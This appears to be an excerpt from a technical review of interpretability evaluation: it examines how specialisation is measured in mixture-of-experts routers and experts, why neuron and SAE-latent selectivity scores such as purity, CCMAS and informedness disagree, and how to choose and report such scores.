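Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts*, score the routing without human labels. They group token occurrences into semantic clusters with a separate, frozen encoder. If $G$ is a token's cluster and $E$ its first-choice expert, the normalised mutual information is

$$\text{NMI}(G,E) = \frac{2\,I(G;E)}{H(G)+H(E)}$$

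where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. They then shuffle the expert assignments within each layer, which keeps each expert's share of the tokens but breaks any link to meaning, and subtract the average score after shuffling. The remainder was 0.143 for their own router, which uses information from nearby tokens and earlier layers. Three other routers scored 0.077, 0.063 and 0.0006.

For the invented expert, we can compute the NMI with source or topic instead of the clusters, recording only whether the expert is the first choice. The NMI is 0.15 for source and about 0.00007 for topic. Shuffling would give about 0.0002 on average for topic, so the small differences between topics are no larger than expected by chance.

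A high NMI doesn't imply that each expert has one meaning. Suppose 16 equally used experts each handle four of 64 equally common clusters. The NMI is 0.8 whether an expert's four clusters are all about medicine or are unrelated. The clusters may also partly follow token identity, in which case a router that always sends the same word to the same expert would score well. Shuffling only among occurrences of the same token would show how much information comes from context.

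### Token identity and subject matter

There is good evidence that token identity and syntax often affect routing more than subject does. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, found no obvious routing patterns by topic, but indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found that many tokens went to a few fixed experts regardless of context. *Self-Routing* (2026) lists the 20 most frequent tokens for each expert over about 4.5 million positions. From the middle layers onward, the lists show stable patterns such as punctuation, function words and numbers.

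Token lists can't always show whether an expert specialises in particular words or in a subject. In OLMoE's layer 7, one expert is the first choice for most occurrences of "Jesus", "Holy" and "Quran", which could reflect either the words themselves or religion as a subject. Muennighoff and colleagues found much more domain specialisation in OLMoE than in Mixtral. They suspect that Mixtral's experts started as copies of the same dense network, which may have limited how far they could diverge.

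A better test is to keep the token fixed and change the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, compared the experts gpt-oss-20b selected for the word "apple" in everyday text and in a coding context. The selected experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. This fits their more general argument that similar hidden states must get similar router scores because the router is a linear map, and that hidden states depend mostly on the token in early layers and increasingly on context later. They think OpenMoE's context-independent routing came from insufficient training.

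Wang and colleagues show, in a simplified model, that load balancing pushes the router to ignore what the tokens in a batch have in common. If a small batch contains mostly medical text, the router has to spread that text over all the experts, which makes it harder for one expert to specialize in medicine. Low purity for a subject may therefore depend as much on the training batches as on the subject.

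### Accuracy lost when an expert is removed

Routing shows which tokens reach an expert, but not whether the model needs that expert to process them. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024) measured whether image classifiers need particular experts for particular inputs. Their layer combines experts with continuous weights, many of them zero, and doesn't require top-$k$ selection or a load-balancing loss.

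They set one expert's weight matrix to zero and recorded the accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If accuracy on class $c$ falls from $y_c$ to $\hat{y}_c$, the relative loss is $d_c = (y_c-\hat{y}_c)/y_c$. With $t$ as the class that loses most, the polysemanticity score is

$$p = \sqrt{(1-d_t)^2 + \sum_{c \neq t} d_c^2}$$

This is the distance from an ideal expert whose removal destroys all accuracy on one class and changes nothing else. Lower is better.

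| Effect of removing the expert | Score |
|---|---:|
| All accuracy lost on one class | 0 |
| All lost on one class and half on another | 0.5 |
| A tenth lost on one class | 0.9 |
| All lost on two classes | 1.0 |
| All lost on 31 classes | 5.5 |

The score mixes specificity with strength. An expert that affects only one class, but weakly, scores lower than one that destroys one class and damages another.

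The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, for classifiers based on CLIP and on DINO, another image model. The images that individual experts processed fit this trend. One expert in a 32-expert layer processed alligators, limousines and a quilt, while many experts in a 256-expert layer processed only images from one class or a broader category.

Some of the fall comes simply from dividing the same classes among more experts. If 32 experts divide 1,000 classes evenly and can't replace one another, each has about 31 classes and scores about 5.5, even if its classes are all breeds of dog. With 1,024 experts, each could have a class to itself. The average also leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing, so the number of those experts should be reported with it. Oldfield and colleagues call class labels an imperfect proxy, and for language models they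 give only examples of specialised experts.

### Features and neurons inside experts

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) examined experts in toy networks with known features. They use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition, so a feature is monosemantic if its direction barely overlaps with those of other features in the same expert, even if it is spread over several neurons.

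For each of two ways of initialising the router, they trained 100 networks with 100 features and ten experts, each with ten dimensions. The table shows how many features each of the 1,000 experts per method represented monosemantically.

| Monosemantic features in the expert | Ordinary random start | Each expert assigned features at the start |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
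| 3 or more | 14 | 56 |

With the ordinary initialization, experts averaged only 0.7 monosemantic features across their ten dimensions. Experts with one monosemantic feature handled 9.6% of all inputs, but 67% of inputs in which that feature was the only one present. Chaudhari and colleagues consider an expert more specialised if it represents more features monosemantically. But if the expert is the unit being scored, an expert with three cleanly separated features still has three meanings.

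In a separate comparison with equal total parameters, networks with more experts had less superposition. The dense network had the most superposition, but also the lowest reconstruction error.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether real models show the same pattern, using sparse probing on 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of LaTeX and code. For each concept, they trained probes on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, then reported the best result. Single neurons in experts often came close to the best F1 that larger sets of neurons reached, while single neurons in dense models did clearly worse. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that select a smaller share of their experts generally did better.

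The comparison favours experts in two ways. OLMoE's result is the best of 1,024 probes, one per expert, while OLMo-7B's is the best of only 32, one per layer. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. If 90% of those tokens carry the concept and the classes aren't rebalanced, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95 because of the router's choice of tokens. Both effects could be stronger in models with sparser routing, because they tend to have more experts and send fewer tokens to each. Choosing the expert on separate data would help with the first effect, and subtracting the F1 of an always-positive probe would help with the second.

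At most, then, the probes show that for many concepts, at least one neuron in one of the experts is a good detector among the tokens that expert receives. They don't show that a typical neuron is monosemantic. They also don't measure whether a whole expert is monosemantic, since an expert made of 1,024 monosemantic neurons could have 1,024 meanings.

The neurons that matter for a subject seem to span several experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six models by the size of their contribution to the layer's output. The top 6.25% overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from the same domain, but by only 15% to 24% between domains. Between 13% and 23% of experts had an unusually high share of the neurons exclusive to a given domain, and the router favoured these experts for that domain,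 though they also served others. Much of the difference between domains remained on tokens that all domains share, so token identity can't explain all of it.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then labeled whole experts. They ranked texts by the largest value of $g_i(\mathbf{x})\lVert E_i(\mathbf{x})\rVert$, the size of the expert's weighted output, and showed 20 of the top 40 to a language model, which wrote a one-sentence label. A judge then had to distinguish ten of the remaining top texts from ten chosen for other experts. The judge's F1 was above 0.8 for most experts in the three models.

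The problem of top examples recurs here. The texts came from two million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000, and the test covers only the extreme end of that range. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, also point out that always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the examples are positive. They repeated the labelling method but counted any text in which the router had selected the expert as a positive, and tested on 15 positives and 85 negatives. Always answering "yes" then gives an F1 of 0.26. The labels averaged 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. For OLMoE, a plain list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored higher than the labels, at 0.34.

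Low scores can also come from bad labels. One OLMoE expert responds to ordinary verbs after words like "to" and "can", but its label mentions only verbs of achievement. The judge accepted just one of the ten positive texts, which gave an F1 of 0.18.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts affect the output as their labels predict. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they generated sentences with a word that should trigger the expert and a word that the expert should promote. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the promoted word. But only eight experts act on each token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert and its contribution was positive. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, less often than the 87.5% expected from uniform routing. The router's consistent selection of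 the expert on sentences written for it is the informative result. The test would not reveal any other roles the expert has.

They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than covering broad domains. As part of their evidence, they sort the vocabulary into clusters and find that the words an expert promotes differ more from the layer's average with 5,000 clusters than with ten. This is weak support, because splitting clusters can't lower the Jensen-Shannon divergence they use to measure the difference, and usually raises it.

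Lasy and colleagues think that most experts combine unrelated specialities. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE latents that best predicted when the expert would be selected. They grouped the latents' descriptions using about 50 clusters. Each expert's 20 latents fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with 16.6 for a random assignment. But an expert for one broad subject could also span several clusters, so 11 clusters needn't mean 11 unrelated meanings.

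Their descriptions of experts are more direct evidence. These descriptions, built from up to 45 latents per expert, scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b on the stricter test, well above the scores of the one-sentence labels. They often list unrelated things. For example, one expert responds to herbs and spices and also to C/C++ preprocessor directives. As with the "buff" latent, the scores rose because the descriptions covered more separate meanings.

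## When scores disagree about the same unit

Neurons and latents also often have a good explanation score despite having several unrelated meanings. Gale and colleagues applied several selectivity measures to the same units of the image classifier AlexNet and found many disagreements between the scores.

### Selectivity scores in AlexNet

They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photos through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the layer after it (fc6) and 2,239 in the last hidden layer (fc7).

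In fc7, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a purity above 0.9 among their strongest images. Recall at perfect precision never exceeded 0.08. Unit fc7.255 reached 0.08 and had a purity of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies, but at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

Across units, purity correlated at 0.38 with CCMAS, 0.30 with recall at 95% precision and 0.15 with maximum informedness. The other correlations among these four scores were between 0.09 and 0.14. Some units had nearly the same CCMAS but completely different purities:

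| Unit | CCMAS | Purity of the 100 strongest images |
|---|---:|---:|
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The rarity of each class largely explains this. If a unit's CCMAS is $s$, its average activation on the class is $(1+s)/(1-s)$ times its average on everything else, or about 28 times for fc6.582. But a typical ImageNet class contains only one image in 1,000, so it still supplies less than 3% of the unit's total activation. The images that activate the unit most strongly can easily come from other classes.

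Many units also had a high CCMAS for more than one class. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, while the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan, with a purity of 0.14. On average, a unit in fc7 scored 0.848 for its best class and 0.831 for its second-best.

### The Monarch butterfly units

Unit fc6.1199 looks like an excellent Monarch detector if one examines only its strongest activations, because 59 of its top 60 images showed Monarchs. Gale and colleagues point out that this is only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, but 60 images can't cover more than 4.8% of them. The unit's activation of exactly 0 on 72 Monarch images is stronger evidence against it. Its CCMAS also implies that Monarchs supplied only about 4% of its total activation.

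Gale and colleagues set each unit's threshold where informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, was highest. They report a false-alarm rate of over 99% for both fc6.1199 and the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91. But this figure is the share of *images above the threshold* that are not Monarchs, which is 1 minus purity. Their methods section defines the false-alarm rate as the share of *non-Monarch images* that activate the unit. By that definition, the unit with informedness of 0.91 can have a false-alarm rate of at most 9%, because its hit rate cannot exceed 100%.

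Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. A unit that fired on every Monarch and on 5% of the other images would have 1,241 hits and about 36,000 false alarms, so 97% of its activating images would not be Monarchs. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 85% would still not be Monarchs.

The reported 99% is also slightly too high. With an informedness of 0.91, the best unit can have at most about 65,000 false alarms, which is 98.1% of its activating images. For fc6.1199, which has an informedness of 0.82 and zero activation on 72 Monarchs, the maximum is 98.7%. At these limits, Monarchs are about 11 and 8 times as common, respectively, among the units' activating images as in the whole dataset. The units therefore carry information about Monarchs, but they would be very poor Monarch detectors at these thresholds.

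### Human judgements of AlexNet units

Gale and colleagues also generated 100 images for each of 3,299 units, using a method that searches for realistic images that activate the unit strongly. Five or six people judged whether the images in each set shared an object, animal or place. The last two columns cover only units for which at least 80% of people said yes.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Object matched the strongest photo's class | Object matched the class with the highest CCMAS |
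|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

For unit conv5.183, people saw dogs and the photo that activated it most strongly showed a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". The conv5 matches come from only about 11 units, so the exact percentages mean little. The instructions also told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that detected only stripes would have counted as uninterpretable. The test is therefore evidence that few hidden units represent whole objects, but it doesn't show that few have a single meaning.

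A unit's Network Dissection score has also conflicted with its strongest activations. In a version of the image classifier GoogLeNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses scored 0.11, well above the 0.04 threshold for counting as a detector. Gale and colleagues tested it on 100,000 ImageNet photos, 300 of them from bus classes, and found none of those 300 among the 100 photos that activated it most. Its average activation was still three times as high on bus photos as on others. Some of the top 100 photos might have had buses in the background, because ImageNet gives each photo only one label, while Network Dissection uses labels for individual pixels.

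### The invented unit's scores side by side

The next table gives the main scores of the invented unit, with "legal" as the concept. For comparison, it also gives approximate scores for a unit with the same activations shuffled among the snippets, and for a unit that fires at 10 on every legal snippet and on no others.

| Score | Invented unit | Shuffled | Perfect detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Purity, 100 strongest | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 |
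| Purity, all active | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Recall, all active | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Informedness, 100 strongest | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Informedness, all active | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| CCMAS | 0.84 | 0 | 1 |
| Effective number of concepts, 100 strongest | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Effective number of concepts, all active | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon separability, by the formula | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Balanced accuracy of "legal text", 100 strongest | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1 |
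| Balanced accuracy of "legal text", all active | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| FMS, if a second latent covers other legal snippets | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Specificity, minus the mean side effect | 8.3 points | 0 | 12 points |
| Specificity, minus the worst side effect | 2 points | 0 | 12 points |

The "shuffled" value for FMS assumes that no latent in the dictionary carries information about legal text. The last two rows assume that removing the perfect detector would lower accuracy on legal text by the same 12 points.

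The unit scores as nearly perfect, mediocre or worse than chance, depending on the row. Most of these disagreements have one of five causes, each of which leaves a pattern one can check for.

**Activation threshold.** Purity, balanced accuracy and the effective number all get much worse when weak activations are included. If scores from several different formulas change together while the labels stay the same, the threshold is the likely cause. Measuring purity in separate activation bands will confirm it.

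*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a conflict between simulation scores and purity, measured as average precision, for published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the whole sample. Simulation tests emphasize strong activations, which could explain this, but Puri and colleagues attribute it to the explainer, whose developers had fine-tuned it on descriptions with high simulation scores.

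The choice of test texts can also raise or lower scores without clearly changing the ranking. When Chen replaced Neuronpedia's stored snippets with ordinary web text, the average simulation score from the judge Jev fell from 0.478 to 0.331, and 44 of 49 latents scored lower. A preregistered test did not show that the stored snippets had distorted the ranking.

**Concept vocabulary.** If the inputs that count against a unit have something in common, the concept list probably lacks a concept for it, such as "professional text" for the invented unit. Reading those inputs is usually the quickest way to check.

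In language models, this problem often arises with words that have several meanings. A neuron that fires on every "bank" looks polysemantic if river banks and savings banks count as separate concepts, but not if the concept is the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identified GPT-2 neurons that respond to particular words and tested whether they distinguish the words' meanings. Of these neurons, 67.3% were blind to meaning and only 0.1% were selective for one meaning. Probes on a group of meaning-blind neurons identified the word 85% of the time but its meaning only 42% of the time, which was near chance.

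Similarity scores depend on which differences the encoder captures. Paulo and Belrose tested whether a small text-embedding model places a latent's activating texts closer to each other than to other texts. This score correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder detection and was close to chance except for the strongest activations. They suspect that the embedding model mostly represented the surrounding text and missed the token that activated the latent.

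Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found a similar result for images in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. In an earlier experiment, people had looked at the images that activated a unit most and least, then chosen which of two new images would activate it more. Klindt and colleagues replaced the people with a measure of perceptual similarity. This measure predicted the human choices moderately well in early layers of the classifier ResNet50 (AUROC up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance), but less well in later ones. Units in later layers are more likely to respond to objects, which can look very different from one photo to the next.

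**Frequency of the concept.** When a concept is rare, a unit can have a good hit rate and a low false-alarm rate but very low purity, as the Monarch units do. If legal text made up 0.1% of the data instead of 10%, the invented unit's informedness would still be 0.33, but its purity over all active snippets would fall from 0.40 to about 0.006. Recomputing purity for several assumed frequencies will show whether the concept's rarity explains the disagreement.

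*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* traces most failures of its sanity tests to rare concepts. It also compares the scores on neurons whose concepts are known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. It pairs each neuron with correct and incorrect concepts and measures how reliably each score ranks the correct pairs higher, where 1 is best. Correlation over the whole dataset reached 0.88, average precision 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81 each. Purity among highly activating inputs reached only 0.67, and correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs reached 0.66. Neurons trained to represent one class are an easy case, so a score that ranks their concepts poorly is unlikely to do better on hidden units.

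**Responding and causing.** A unit may respond strongly to a concept but have little effect on it, or affect concepts that it barely responds to. The invented unit's total activation is 2.6 times as high on legal text as on medical text, but removing it does only 1.2 times as much damage on legal text. The "primary" latent that Arad and colleagues found is an extreme case in a real model. This difference between responding and causing is the likely explanation if an activation score and an intervention score still disagree with weak activations included.

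Puri and colleagues measured effects with a score called faithfulness. They changed a unit's activation by several factors while the model wrote, and had a judge count how many of the resulting texts contained the described concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the unit at zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share for any factor, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

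In Gemma-2-2B, neurons and SAE latents had similar purities, 0.61 and 0.69, but faithfulness was 0.01 for neurons and 0.16 for latents. However, Puri and colleagues intervened differently on the two. They multiplied a neuron's current activation, which does little if that activation is near zero, but set latents to multiples of their highest observed activation. The faithfulness score also misses units that suppress their concept, because it counts only increases.

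When a unit has high purity but low recall, this suggests that other units cover the cases it misses. The evidence is stronger if a probe improves sharply when a second unit is added, or if ablation has little effect until several units are removed together.

Tian and colleagues compared explanation scores with sensitivity, the share of newly written, similar texts on which a latent fires. Across 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million, the two scores correlated at only 0.24. Of the 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Annotators rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves, so poor text quality doesn't explain the failures. Absorption by a narrower latent could explain such gaps, but the test doesn't identify which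 other latents fired.

### Weak correlations and noise

Two scores can also disagree because one or both are noisy. The next table lists correlations between scores for the same units. The correlations are not all of the same type, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

| Study | Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Gale and colleagues | Purity and CCMAS | 0.38 |
| Gale and colleagues | Purity and maximum informedness | 0.15 |
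| Tian and colleagues | Explanation score and sensitivity | 0.24 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Fuzzing and detection | 0.71 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Text-embedding similarity and human intruder detection | 0.48 |
| Filus and Pokuciński | TMS and MS | 0.22 to 0.93 |

Tian and colleagues tested each latent on only ten new texts. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has a 3.3% chance of firing on five or fewer of them, so even if all 1,347 latents had that sensitivity, about 44 would score 0.5 or lower by chance. This could account for a good part of the 82 latents that scored that low, but not for the 23 that scored 0.2 or lower, since chance would produce only about 0.1 of those. Tian and colleagues also found that latents with high sensitivity but low explanation scores mostly looked interpretable, and they attribute the low scores to noise in the automated test.

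If two scores have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ and independent errors, their expected correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, even if they measure the same thing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* redraws the activating texts for Pythia-160M and reports reliabilities that limit the expected correlation between detection and fuzzing to about 0.25. Paulo and Belrose could find a higher correlation, 0.71, because their setup was different, and perhaps because both tests used the same descriptions.

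Purity had no measurable reliability under these redraws, at −0.01 for Pythia-160M and −0.08 for Apertus-8B. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents from one draw also overlapped with the ten best from another only about as much as two random lists would, or less. Two random lists of ten from about 250 latents share 0.4 latents on average. Picking the "most monosemantic" latents from a single small sample may therefore be almost random.

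### A procedure for choosing and reporting a score

1. **State the question.** "Is this latent monosemantic?" is too vague to choose a score. "Will this latent catch most toxic messages without many false alarms?" specifies the concept, the type of data and the errors that matter.

2. **Choose the score that answers it.** The table below gives suggestions for three common purposes.

3. **Add a score from another family.** Two scores based on the same top examples will share the same blind spots. Report the two separately. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find suitable latents for a concept, averages scores for activation rank, selectivity and steering. A latent with 90, 90 and 0 gets the same 60 as one with 60 on all three, although it is useless for steering.

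4. **Include a null baseline.** Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained a classifier to recognise parts of speech from selected BERT neurons. It was 95% accurate with the 30 neurons from the best selection method, but also 81% accurate with 30 random ones. Interventions need random units as well. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, removing random neurons gave a specificity score of 0.32, higher than the 0.24 for meaning-blind neurons. Neurons selective for one of a word's two meanings scored 0.66 and 2.52.

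5. **Vary the threshold, the vocabulary and the sample.** Use at least one strict and one loose threshold, a coarser and a finer concept list, and several random draws of inputs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* suggests treating scores with caution if their reliability across draws is below 0.5, or if the overlap between lists of top latents is less than twice what chance would give.

6. **Publish the distribution over units.** Include the number of units that never fired, the number with too few active inputs to score, and the number of inputs behind each score. For explanation scores, also describe the test setup.

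An average over units can hide poor scores among the ones that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Across the SAEs examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The most dominant latents also tended to be less interpretable. Suppose ten latents in a dictionary of 10,000 score 0.5 and the rest score 0.9. The plain average is 0.90, but if those ten supply 30% of the activation, the average weighted by share of activation is 0.78. Publishing both averages takes almost no extra work.

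| Purpose | Main score | Check from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a unit | Correlation or average precision for the label, on a natural sample | Effect of changing the unit on the labelled concept |
| Steering with a unit | Intervention specificity, using the worst side effect | Label shares in the activating set, to find side effects worth testing |
| Monitoring with a unit | Recall and purity at the alarm threshold, at the concept's real frequency | Sparse probing, to see whether more units catch the missed cases |

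A label has to fit weak activations as well as strong ones, or include the range of activations it applies to. The label "legal text" would need to include that range for the invented unit.

For steering, it makes sense to discard latents with low output scores first, then measure the specificity of the rest at a steering strength that produces the desired effect. A latent that fires on several things, and so has low purity, can still be useful if raising it reliably produces one concept and leaves the text fluent.

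Monitoring is the most demanding of the three uses because missed cases and false alarms both matter. With its threshold set to the top 60 images, unit fc6.1199 would raise one false alarm but miss 1,182 of the 1,241 Monarchs. At the threshold with the highest informedness, it would detect between 82% and 94% of them but raise tens of thousands of false alarms. Neither threshold is much use for monitoring, so the next step would be to test whether a probe on several units does better.
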